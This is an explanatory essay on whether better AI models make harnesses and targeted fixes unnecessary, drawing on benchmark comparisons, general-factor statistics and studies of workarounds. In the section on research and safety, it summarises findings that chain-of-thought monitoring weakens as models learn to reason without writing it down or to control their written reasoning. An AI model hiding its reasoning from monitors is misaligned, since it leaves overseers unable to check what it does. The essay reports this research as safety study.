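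The team repeated the comparison on the 40 tasks of NatureBench, where agents try to beat the published results of recent scientific papers. Each run lasted eight hours. With GLM 5.2, the plain session beat the published result in 21.7% of cases, AiScientist in 17.5% and MLEvolve in 10.8%. With Kimi K3, the figures were 26.7%, 27.1% and 11.7%. With both models, the gap between the plain session and AiScientist was too small to show which was better. MLEvolve may have been at a disadvantage because the benchmark counts the best score from any number of attempts, and MLEvolve submitted about half as many attempts as the others.

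The models had plenty of room to improve on both benchmarks, so a lack of room doesn't explain why the published harnesses didn't help.

The plain session used more tokens because it sent its whole history back to the model at every step. With GLM 5.2, its tokens cost an estimated $12.12 per run, about six times AiScientist's $1.95. But renting the graphics processor for 24 hours costs between $24 and $85, so the whole run was only about 12% to 39% more expensive. For work that needs little hardware, such as answering customer emails, the token bill would matter much more.

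Brilliantov and colleagues built the plain session, and they acknowledge that they may have tuned it more carefully than the rival harnesses. But they also fixed bugs in those harnesses and tried other settings, which sometimes made a large difference. On a ten-task subset, MLEvolve with DeepSeek V4 Flash had a medal rate of 0% at maximum reasoning effort and 25% at medium effort, because shorter reasoning let the harness try more than three times as many programs. The main comparison used medium effort.

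The researchers list other limits too. The cost of 24-hour runs kept them to three or four per task, so they are less confident in the size of the plain session's advantage than in the finding that it is no worse. They hardly explored coordination between agents. Most of the evidence comes from public Kaggle competitions, whose solutions the models may have seen in training. A comparison with 1,350 real solutions found no sign of copied code, but the models may still have learned which methods tend to win.

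### Whether post-training replaced the harness

The recorded sessions suggest that the search machinery added so little because the agent already did similar work without it. In a competition to identify individual whales from photographs of their tails, the agent in the plain session settled on a two-stage method within its first 17 saved versions. It then saved 63 more, each improving one part, such as the image network or the threshold for declaring a whale new. It chose what to keep and what to change, much as a search rule would, and reused earlier code instead of starting again. Across ten tasks, its techniques were also relatively unusual, so it wasn't simply following a standard recipe.

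Brilliantov and colleagues offer an explanation under the heading "Post-training ate the harness". Developers increasingly train models inside a coding agent and reward them for planning, running code and fixing errors over many steps. The researchers suggest, as a hypothesis for future work, that this training now teaches models to do what harness designers used to build into the software around them.

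Their evidence comes from DeepSeek V4. The preview versions did about equally well through chat and with direct access, while the final versions did clearly better with direct access. The researchers say the final versions had similar base models but much more training as coding agents. This fits the hypothesis, but it covers only one model family, and outsiders can't tell what else changed between the versions. A stronger test would take one base model, vary only the amount of agent training, and run each version with and without the harness parts.

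If the hypothesis is right, the same training makes a harness's shell more valuable, because the model learns to use it, and makes search rules and retry loops less valuable, because the model learns to search and retry without them. Those rules and loops would then be becoming less useful, as step-by-step prompts did, mainly because of broad training and only partly because models are larger.

### Coding harnesses with the model held constant

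A harness can also stop improving while its model stays the same. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 35 successive releases of the harness Qwen Code with one fixed model on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The share of bugs fixed did not improve significantly, but later releases used nearly twice as many tokens. Releases with more new features tended to score higher, and a modest overall gain would be easy to miss with only 50 tasks. Because the model never changed, the experiment can't show whether better models make harness fixes unnecessary. It does show that months of harness engineering may add little even before a better model arrives.

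*SWE-Serve* (Williams, Farris and colleagues, 2026) compared mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that gives the model a command line and little else, with the harnesses that leading developers build for their own models. Each model attempted 53 tasks three times, all involving software that runs AI models for users. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 75.5% of attempts in mini-SWE-agent and 73.6% in OpenAI's Codex. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 75.5% in mini-SWE-agent and 69.8% in Anthropic's Claude Code. These gaps are three and nine attempts out of 159, too small to prove that the minimal harness is better. But the results show no benefit from the developers' harnesses on these tasks, even though about a quarter of attempts in mini-SWE-agent failed.

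The largest of these experiments covers 642 coding tasks. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, ran three open-weight models in mini-SWE-agent and in two harnesses with extra tools for reading, searching and editing files:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

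The task accounted for 32% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, the model for 2.7% and the harness for 0.3%. Most of the rest was variation between individual runs. These figures depend on which harnesses and models the researchers compared. All three harnesses were fairly simple, and two of the models solved at least 96% of the tasks with at least one harness, which left little room for the choice of harness to affect their results.

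The harness looks more important when its effect is measured as a share of failures. Moving Kimi K3 from Pi to OpenCode raised its score by only 1.7 points but removed about two fifths of its failures. The same change removed almost half of Inkling's failures. The difference for Kimi K3 was statistically significant, though each model attempted each task only once in each harness. The differences for GLM-5.3 could all be due to chance. The weakest model gained the most points, but one of the two strong models still depended on its harness to avoid a good part of its remaining failures.

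Harnesses with similar scores can differ a lot in how many tokens they use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, while GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in all three harnesses. The choice of harness may therefore still matter when it no longer affects accuracy.

### The shrinking gap on SWE-bench

Comparing models from different years gives a more direct view of whether harnesses matter less over time. Guo and colleagues collected published scores on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks. Some models appear both in mini-SWE-agent, about 100 lines of code in its basic form, and in their developer's own harness. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the minimal harness scored 52.8% and the developer's harness 63.7%, a gap of 10.9 points. The model failed 47.2% of the tasks in the minimal harness, so the developer's harness removed 10.9 ÷ 47.2, or about 23%,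 of those failures. The same calculation for other models gives:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Developer's harness | Gap (points) | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.7% | 10.9 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.7% | 7.8 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 80.9% | 4.1 | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 76.2% | 2.0 | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.8% | 80.6% | 1.8 | 8% |

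The gap falls from 10.9 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 7.8 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Pro. Most of the first drop occurs because Claude Sonnet 4 has fewer failures left to remove, since the share removed barely changes between the two Claude models. That share falls sharply, to 8%, with the switch to Google's models. This could mean that newer models need less help, or that Google's harness adds less than Anthropic's.

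Even the smaller decline among the Claude models is uncertain, because the runs aren't fully matched. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent with extended reasoning but 74.4% with a medium setting. If the lower score is the baseline, Anthropic's harness would appear to remove 25% of failures, and the decline would disappear. OpenAI's scores don't show a decline either. Its GPT-5 generation scored 72.8% in mini-SWE-agent and 80.0% in a proprietary harness, which is 26% fewer failures, though the model versions and settings may differ. Companies also report their own best results, which may include several attempts at each task. These scores are therefore little evidence for the strong claim, but they clearly support the weak one, since Claude Opus 4.5 in a harness of about 100 lines of code beat Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's full harness.

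### Where harnesses still make a large difference

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of jobs done through a computer's command line, the choice of harness still mattered a great deal. Guo and colleagues found 20 models with public results in at least three harnesses. The median difference between a model's best and worst harness was 13.6 points. Here are four of the models:

| Model | Worst harness | Best harness | Share of failures removed |
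|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33.9% | 49.6% | 24% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 64.7% | 78.4% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0% | 76.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.4% | 80.2% | 51% |

The share is larger for the three newer models than for GPT-5, the opposite of what we would expect if the strong claim were true. This may partly be because comparing the best and worst harness exaggerates the difference, especially for models that many teams have tried. Some teams may also have designed their harness around this benchmark. But the worst results for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro came from Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, serious products from the companies that trained the models. Better models could still beat older ones in good harnesses. For example, GPT-5.5 scored 82.2% in OpenAI's ordinary Codex harness, higher than GPT-5.3-Codex scored in its best one.

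The extra accuracy can require much more input. With Claude Opus 4.6, a harness called Meta-Harness scored 76.4% and a simpler one, Terminus 2, scored 62.9%. Meta-Harness gave the model about 755,000 tokens of input in a typical run, more than nine times as many as Terminus 2 did.

AI models can now improve harnesses themselves. In *HarnessX* (2026), a group called the Darwin Agent Team had Claude Opus 4.6 study the logs of another model's runs and edit that model's harness, for up to 15 rounds. The table shows the gain in points, with the share of failures removed in brackets:

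| Benchmark | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 44.0 (94%) | 20.9 (90%) | 11.2 (68%) |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 13.0 (20%) | 18.0 (40%) | 16.0 (40%) |
| GAIA (research questions) | 17.1 (21%) | 0.0 (0%) | 9.7 (37%) |
| SWE-bench Verified (55 tasks) | 18.2 (24%) | 18.2 (33%) | 10.9 (46%) |
| τ³-Bench (customer service) | 1.1 (17%) | 14.5 (61%) | 5.4 (52%) |

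The harnesses still helped strong models considerably. On SWE-bench Verified, the harness removed nearly half of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures, compared with about a quarter for Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest model. The Darwin Agent Team concludes that weaker models tend to benefit most, which is true on some benchmarks if the benefit is measured in points gained rather than the share of failures removed.

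The reported gains are probably too high, however. *HarnessX* measured them on the same tasks that Claude used to improve the harness, gave the models two attempts at each task, and reported the best round. GPT-5.4 reached 63.6% on SWE-bench Verified in the third round but fell to 50.9% by the fifth, leaving a gain of 5.4 points instead of 18.2.

GPT-5.4 also started surprisingly low, solving 45.5% of the 55 tasks in the original harness, while Guo and colleagues list it at 78.2% on the full benchmark in mini-SWE-agent. The 55 tasks may be harder than average, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 started at 76.4% on them. Much of GPT-5.4's gain may therefore have come from repairing a harness that suited it badly, and a simple harness might have worked as well as the repaired one.

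The evidence of lasting value is clearer for harnesses that strong models write for weaker ones, at least on narrow tasks. In the experiment by Qian and colleagues on questions about characters' beliefs, the best harness raised GPT-5.4-mini's average score from 49% to 91%. Switching to the larger GPT-5.4 without a harness helped less. It scored 62%, while GPT-5.4-mini averaged 76% across all the harnesses written for it.

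More than half of those harnesses contained ordinary code that worked out some of the answers by rule, so the model didn't have to do reasoning it was unreliable at. A harness designed by people did better, bringing GPT-5.4-mini to 93.9% and the stronger Gemini-3.5-flash to 94.1%. This cut Gemini's lead from 27 points to 0.2 and removed about three quarters of Gemini's failures. The harnesses written by models had sometimes made Gemini worse, but that may be more because the harnesses were poor than because Gemini didn't need one. These methods depend on knowing in advance what kind of question the model will get, and an engineer building a general assistant doesn't know that.

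## Statistics on whether abilities rise together

The experiments on prompts and harnesses each test a few fixes on a handful of models, but benchmark scores are available for hundreds of models and many more kinds of task. If models that improve in general also improve at tasks nobody worked on, scores on unrelated benchmarks should rise together.

### Correlations and components

Here are invented scores for eight models on two benchmarks:

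| Model | Released | Maths | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 10 | 20 |
| B | 2023 | 15 | 30 |
| C | 2023 | 20 | 15 |
| D | 2023 | 25 | 25 |
| E | 2026 | 70 | 75 |
| F | 2026 | 75 | 85 |
| G | 2026 | 80 | 70 |
| H | 2026 | 85 | 80 |

A rank correlation measures whether two benchmarks put the models in a similar order. It is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. To calculate it for *n* models, rank them on each benchmark and find the difference *d* between each model's two ranks:

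rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n³ − n)

Model B is second from the bottom in maths and fourth from the bottom in coding, so its d² is 4. The d² values for all eight models add up to 20, so the rank correlation is 1 − 120 ÷ 504, or about 0.76.

Principal component analysis shows how few numbers per model are needed to reproduce the whole table of scores. It first puts the benchmarks on a common scale. The first component is the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance, a measure of how much the models differ. The second component captures the most of the remaining variance, and so on.

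With two positively correlated benchmarks, the first component is the average of the two rescaled scores. Its share of the variance is (1 + r) ÷ 2, where *r* is the ordinary correlation, calculated from the scores instead of the ranks. In the invented table *r* is 0.96, so a single number per model captures 98% of the variance. The first component would capture 50% if the two benchmarks were unrelated, and only about 10% with ten unrelated benchmarks. Researchers call a component a general factor when it captures most of the variance and every benchmark contributes to it positively. Some use factor analysis, a related method that separates out the variation specific to each benchmark.

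### How strong the general factor is

Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. (Epoch AI's description of its method gives 15 benchmarks and swaps the last two figures, but closer agreement within a category is more plausible.) The small gap suggests that the correlations don't come mainly from benchmarks that test the same subject.

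A single factor also accounts for most of the variance in two larger sets of scores. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, report 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, reports 79.4% for 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks, using scores collected on 6 July 2026. A configuration is a model at one reasoning setting, so the same model can appear more than once. Both studies took their scores from the leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis, so they don't independently confirm each other.

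For comparison, a general factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance in human cognitive tests (Krakauer, 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*). AI models' abilities therefore seem to rise together more than people's do, at least on these benchmarks. The result depends on what the benchmarks cover. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* attributes only about half the variance to the first component in a more varied collection that includes video, games and operating a computer. Many models had no score on many of those benchmarks, and Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates based on similar models, so the exact share is less certain.

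Epoch AI relies on this common pattern for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the index whose best score has been rising by 14 points a year. The index gives each model one capability level, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 0.1, a model 10 points higher should score 73% and a model 10 points lower 27%. Epoch AI estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so it can compare an old model with a new one even after the old model's benchmarks have become too easy. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When it launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of software task that a model could complete.

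A single index can describe most models fairly well but be inaccurate for some. A highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very good in its own field. Epoch AI also calculates separate ECIs for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity, and a model with a general ECI of 155 may have a maths ECI of 160.

Zhu tested how well an AI model's scores on eleven benchmarks predict its score on a twelfth. Four of the twelve benchmarks covered professional work or jobs with many steps, such as operating a command line. For these four, the model's average on the other eleven explained 77% of the variance in scores. Using three factors instead of one average raised this to 81%, a small but statistically reliable improvement, with the kind of statistical model that predicted best. The single average did better with other kinds, which predicted less well. The eleven predictors included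 the other professional benchmarks, which made prediction easier.

An engineer can therefore expect a model with better general scores to do better on most new tasks. But the typical error was nearly half a standard deviation, so a model can easily do worse on one task than its average suggests.

### Models from different years

In the invented table, maths and coding scores have a strong rank correlation of 0.76 overall, but the correlation is zero among the four models from 2023 and zero among the four from 2026. The overall correlation comes entirely from the newer models being better at both. Maths scores would therefore not help someone predict which of two current models is better at coding.

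Epoch AI warns that its correlations partly reflect this effect. One of its benchmarks includes models from 2019 to 2025, and models released that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Another includes only models released since December 2024, so its ranking can more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

Two researchers have tried to remove the effect of release dates. Krakauer took 19 models' scores on five benchmarks, fitted a straight-line trend over time to each benchmark, and analysed how far each model was above or below the trend. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu made a similar adjustment, and the first factor's share of the variance the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for that change runs from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33, so its size is very uncertain.

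Real models therefore differ from the invented ones. Release dates inflate the general factor, but a strong factor remains after controlling for them. Models that are better at one thing than others released around the same time tend to be better at other things too.

Model size may explain much of the remaining correlation between tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analysed scores from a leaderboard of open models and found that the dominant factor appeared to be a proxy for size. Removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48, according to Zhu. Kearns considers the effect of size a serious problem for measuring a distinct ability such as mathematical reasoning. It is less of a problem for the rising-tide claim, which predicts that larger models will be better at nearly everything. The correlation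 with size can't show whether size alone improved each ability or whether developers also trained their larger models better in each area.

### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer argues that the general factor peaked in early 2024 and has since declined. Among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance on five benchmarks. Among seven models from the following six months, it accounted for 77%. Krakauer attributes the drop to specialisation: developers had all been building larger models with more data, then began to focus on different areas, such as code and long reasoning. If the decline continued, general improvement would become a less reliable way to remove a particular weakness.

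With only seven models per period, the 15-point drop could easily depend on which models had complete scores. The average score also rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. As scores bunch near the top of a benchmark, more of the remaining differences are noise, which lowers correlations even if the models' abilities haven't diverged. For models released since September 2024, Krakauer reports an even lower share of 64% on four benchmarks, but only four models had all the scores. A second factor seems to appear in that group, separating deep reasoning from broad recall, though Krakauer says the sample is too small to confirm it.

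Krakauer also subtracts the general factor from all 19 models' scores. Seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks are then negatively correlated, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer takes this as a sign that gains in one ability come with losses in another, but the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. If a model scores 70 and 80 on two tests and we subtract its average of 75, the remainders are −5 and +5, so a model that is above its own average on one test must be below it on the other. With five benchmarks that count equally and have equally variable remainders, the average correlation must be −0.25, almost exactly Krakauer's figure.

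The positively correlated pairs are more informative. After the subtraction, scores on competition maths and graduate-level science questions still rose together, as did scores on school maths and short programming tasks. This suggests that some abilities are related in ways the general factor doesn't explain, although 19 models is a small sample.

### One underlying ability or many separate efforts

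Even a strong and stable general factor would not show why abilities rise together, because benchmark scores would look much the same in either of two possible worlds that Epoch AI describes. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, and all a developer can do is raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities that each require separate work, and these improve together because customers want all of them and developers have the resources to work on them all at once.

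Weaknesses would disappear as a by-product of general progress only if abilities rise together because of something like a shared underlying ability. If they rise together because developers work on many of them at once, areas that no developer cared about would stay weak.

Epoch AI finds a little evidence for the contingent world in its second component, which it calls "Claudiness". Models score high on this component if, given their general level, they are better than expected at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer or doing office work, and worse than expected at vision and very hard maths. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. The five lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5 and several versions of GPT-4o.

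This fits Anthropic's known focus on agentic coding. If all abilities rose together, that focus should also have made Claude exceptional at advanced maths, and it didn't. However, the second component was only borderline significant compared with what random data would produce, and Epoch AI doesn't consider it strong evidence. Developers' heavy spending on specialised practice environments might be a better sign that each improvement needs its own targeted work. But they could be spending heavily because practice in one area helps in others, as Amodei says of Anthropic's environments.

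Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks they haven't seen in training, to check whether the scores still follow the general factor. Undisclosed training data makes this hard to arrange. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also tend to attract attention, which creates a selection effect.

Haznitrama and colleagues ran a similar comparison, using three tests adapted from human psychology that cover abstract patterns, keeping track of hidden objects and noticing when a rule has changed. Across ten models, the overall score had a correlation of 0.86 with the average of eleven standard benchmarks, which favours the deep world. But the picture version of one test, Raven's matrices, in which the model chooses the missing piece of a grid of shapes to complete the pattern, had a correlation of only 0.09 with that average.

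Models that do well on standard, mostly text-based benchmarks evidently don't always do well on visual puzzles. As a targeted fix, the researchers gave the models hints about the kinds of pattern to look for. On average the hints made no significant difference, perhaps because the models couldn't apply them. The correlations between benchmark and puzzle scores are imprecise because they cover ten models at most. Some developers may also have trained their models on similar puzzles.

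A training experiment would test more directly whether abilities support each other or only rise together. A developer could train copies of one model on different subjects, then measure how much each copy improved on the subjects it wasn't trained on. Large gains there would mean that abilities support each other, which correlations between finished models can't establish.

### Thousands of work tasks

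Most benchmarks cover subjects that developers follow closely, but Mertens and colleagues at MIT FutureTech studied ordinary work. In the July 2026 version of their study, they tested 41 language models on more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. They collected up to two examples of each task, and five of the models answered each example. People with experience of the work gave more than 60,000 ratings on a scale from 1 to 9, where 7 or higher meant that a manager could use the answer without edits. The models reached that standard 60% of the time.

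The researchers modeled how the chance of success, *p*, changes with the time a task takes a person. Each tenfold increase in that time lowered the log-odds of success, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), by 0.27, which would reduce a 60% success rate by about 6.6 percentage points.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that success falls much more steeply with task length on software and research tasks. According to the conference organiser AI Engineer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at nearly all of METR's tasks that take people about four minutes or less, but struggled with the longest ones. When Mertens and colleagues applied their formula to METR's data, each tenfold increase in task length lowered the log-odds of success by 1.08, four times as much.

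The difference determines who benefits from a better model. Suppose two models each succeed at 60% of one-hour tasks, one with MIT's slope and the other with METR's. A new release then raises the log-odds of success by 0.5 at every length:

| Time the task takes a person | MIT's slope | METR's slope |
|---|---|---|
| 36 seconds | 72% → 81% | 93% → 96% |
| 6 minutes | 66% → 76% | 82% → 88% |
| 1 hour | 60% → 71% | 60% → 71% |
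| 10 hours | 53% → 65% | 34% → 46% |
| 100 hours | 47% → 59% | 15% → 22% |

With the flat slope, success rates rise by 9 to 12 points on tasks of every length. The steep slope produces the largest gains on medium-length tasks, because models already do most short tasks and still fail most long ones. Mertens and colleagues call the flat pattern a rising tide and the steep one a crashing wave, in which models go from nearly always failing at tasks of a certain length to nearly always succeeding.

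The MIT researchers considered several explanations for their disagreement with METR. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks hardly changed the slope of METR's curve. Errors in workers' estimates of how long tasks take would flatten the MIT curve, but they would have to be implausibly large to explain the whole gap. The researchers think the kind of task matters more. METR's tasks mostly have definite right answers, such as finding a subtle bug, while many of the MIT tasks are open-ended. A long program can fail because of one wrong step, but a long report with one weak paragraph may still be usable.

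Newer models improved by similar amounts across most kinds of occupation, which is more relevant to the rising-tide claim about fixes than breadth across task lengths. On tasks that involve text, success rates ranged from 49.8% for legal work to 69.0% for installation, maintenance and repair. Developers probably hadn't worked on most of these occupations one by one, so these gains are better evidence than gains on famous benchmarks that specific abilities improve as a by-product of general progress. But the tasks may have been less varied than the occupations, since nearly all of them required a short written answer.

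Models with more than 100 billion parameters beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks, and their advantage shrank as tasks got longer. Newer leading models improved on older ones by about the same amount at every length, so size alone doesn't explain why they did better on long tasks.

On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. At that pace, the share of tasks they fail halves roughly every two to three years. Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030, but they treat this as a fast scenario because growth in compute may slow.

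The tasks were easier to attempt than real jobs. The researchers kept only tasks where GPT-4 judged that a language model could save at least 10% of the time, put all the necessary information into the prompt, and asked for no more than 700 words. Models didn't have to open files, use other software or talk to colleagues. Murray notes in *How will AI automation hit* that in practice such information may be hard to gather or legally restricted. A harness or a fix that supplies information is most useful in those situations, so the study leaves out much of what such fixes do. It also didn't compare answers with and without any fix.

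### Uneven progress in research and safety

Abilities can rise together and still be at very different levels. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reported how often coding agents completed OpenAI staff's research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs models for users. A targeted fix could therefore raise the success rate far more on the coding task than on the monitoring task.

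OpenAI's figures by task length look more like abilities rising together. Between March and October, success on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%, and success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. The gains are nearly equal, at 23 and 22 percentage points. However, researchers may have given agents different tasks as the agents improved, and OpenAI could have improved the harness as well as the model.

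In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with general capability and training compute. They warned that developers could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. Such a correlation suggests that a better model might fix the problem without a targeted fix, and that safety research is more valuable where the correlation is weak or negative, because safety may not improve there as models become more capable.

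OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how well developers can check what an agent is doing by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts. Developers often use this safety check, but it is likely to become less reliable. It works less well if the model can solve hard problems without writing its reasoning down, or if it can control what the written reasoning contains. OpenAI measured both abilities and found that models better at predicting text, the skill that training on text develops, were also better at reasoning without writing. It also found that reinforcement learning and training on text produced by other models could increase control over the written reasoning.

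OpenAI calls these two measures imperfect proxies, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. If so, this weakness would be worse in more capable models, and developers would need to do more targeted work on monitoring with each generation.

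## How one ability can make up for another that is missing

A language model that multiplies badly without tools can still give the right answer by writing and running code. The weakness remains, and it shows again when the model can't run code. So even if abilities don't all improve together, a better model may need fewer fixes because it can use its strong abilities in place of its weak ones.

Sometimes the model finds a workaround itself, as o3 did when it wrote slow, simple programs to check its faster ones. In other cases an engineer first has to add something, such as a search engine or a place to keep notes, which is itself a targeted fix.

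### A weak step in a longer job

Suppose a job has two steps that must both succeed. A model succeeds at the first 95% of the time and at the second 40% of the time, and the two results are independent. It then completes 0.95 × 0.4 = 38% of jobs.

| Change | First step | Second step | Whole job |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 40% | 38% |
| Perfect the first step | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Work around the second step | 95% | 80% | 76% |

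Improving what the model already does well adds only two points, while the workaround doubles the success rate.

General improvements to a model help more once it has a workaround for a missing ability. Suppose the second step of a job is remembering what a client asked for last month, and the workaround is a file of notes. The model has to write down the right thing, then later find it and apply it. If each of these works 90% of the time, the second step works 81% of the time. If the rest of the job works 95% of the time, the model completes 77% of jobs. A better model that raises both 90% figures to 95% completes 86% of jobs, although its own memory is no better.

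General improvements in a model make up for a missing ability only if the model can use another ability to get the same result reliably enough and at an acceptable cost. The average cost of a success is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate, so a workaround that doubles the success rate saves money as long as each attempt costs less than twice as much. This assumes that failures are easy to spot and do no damage. If failures go unnoticed, a success rate of 76% may still be too low to rely on.

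A model's reasoning can make up for poor vision on visual puzzles if it gets the puzzles as text. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that leading models score 15 to 40 points higher on an IQ test made of Raven's matrices when they get the puzzles as text instead of pictures. But someone has to describe the pictures first, and a model with poor vision can't do that reliably.

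### Code in place of mental arithmetic

*Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five small models without tools on 16,991 multiplication problems, allowing only enough output for the answer. Qwen3.5-2B solved about two thirds of the problems with one- or two-digit numbers, but only 26.5% of those with two three-digit numbers. Its wrong answers were off by an average of 1.1%, which is fine for a rough estimate but makes the errors hard to notice on an invoice. The smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B did slightly better overall, 60.8% against 56.4%, so extra size didn't help here.

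Larger models have partly overcome their weakness at multiplying without written reasoning. Most of the models in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) solved more than 90% of three-digit multiplications this way. Even leading models still couldn't do five-digit multiplication unless they wrote out the steps.

Code removes the limit, because a computer can multiply whole numbers of any length exactly. But the model can still choose the wrong thing to calculate. *From Proof to Program* (2025), a study of reasoning errors that arise when models can use Python, used an AI judge to sort 3,472 competition maths problems. The judge classed 1,679 of them, nearly half, as problems where code would help but would not be enough.

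An engineer who added a calculator to a chatbot can probably remove it when a newer model can write code to do the arithmetic, though the model still needs somewhere to run that code.

### Search in place of stored knowledge

A model stores facts from its training unevenly. Khoja and Hiscott report that GPT-5, without internet access, invented answers to more than 30% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of specific facts. Anthropic's models invented answers much less often, which suggests that developers can reduce the problem through training. Models can avoid it more completely by searching for the answers. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a corrected version of the test, reports nearly perfect scores when models have tools.

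More reasoning does little to make up for facts a model lacks. *DeepStress* (2026) took away the search tool from two small OpenAI models and varied how hard they reasoned. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from Wikipedia, gpt-5-mini scored 61% at low effort and 69% at high effort. On BrowseComp-Plus, which asks for much more obscure facts, it scored 2% at every effort level.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) points out that questions combining several facts are harder still, because the model is less likely to have stored all of them. If there is an 80% chance that it has stored each fact, there is only a 51% chance that it has stored all three facts a question needs.

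Stored knowledge can also substitute for search. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) turned off search on four benchmarks and gave models four attempts at each question. They got at least one attempt right on 20% to 62% of the questions, depending on the model and benchmark, with an average of 39%. Many of these questions evidently did not test search. On HLE, a set of very hard academic questions, tools added only 5.8 to 9.0 points for three of the models, perhaps because the difficulty is more often in reasoning than in looking up facts.

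A more capable model may need to search less often for public facts, but it will still need a source for last night's election result or a company's internal prices.

### Long contexts and notes in place of lasting memory

A deployed model normally loses whatever it worked out in a conversation when that conversation ends. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to amnesia. One workaround is to keep the entire history in the context window. Another is to have the model write notes for later sessions, for example about where to look first when a certain kind of bug appears again.

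Both depend on the model using large amounts of text well. In *LEAPS*, Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026) distinguish three abilities that this requires. Recall is finding a fact in the text. State tracking is working out how things stand after a long series of changes, such as where three balls are after hundreds of cup swaps. Pattern learning is inferring a tendency from many examples, such as how a particular chess player likes to move. They tested 30 models on 12 new sets of tasks.

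Leading models had nearly perfect recall even at 512,000 tokens, but the other two abilities declined with length. The scores below are in standard deviations above or below the average for all models and lengths:

| Model | State tracking, 8,000 tokens | State tracking, 128,000 | Pattern learning, 8,000 | Pattern learning, 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.07 | 1.28 | 1.59 | 1.24 |
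| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.04 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.04 | 0.52 | 1.51 | 1.17 |
| Simple guessing | −0.16 | −0.40 | 0.13 | −0.04 |

The decline in pattern learning is more surprising, because more examples should make a pattern easier to find. At 512,000 tokens, leading models often did no better than simple guessing on three of the state-tracking tasks.

More capable models do cope better. GPT-5.6 Sol tracked states at 128,000 tokens more accurately than all but one of the open-weight models did at 8,000. Yen and colleagues also told the models not to use code, although a short program could follow the cups perfectly. A model with a computer could therefore use the first workaround to make up for weaknesses in the second. Writing such a program is much harder when the state is less clearly defined, as with what a client has gradually come to expect.

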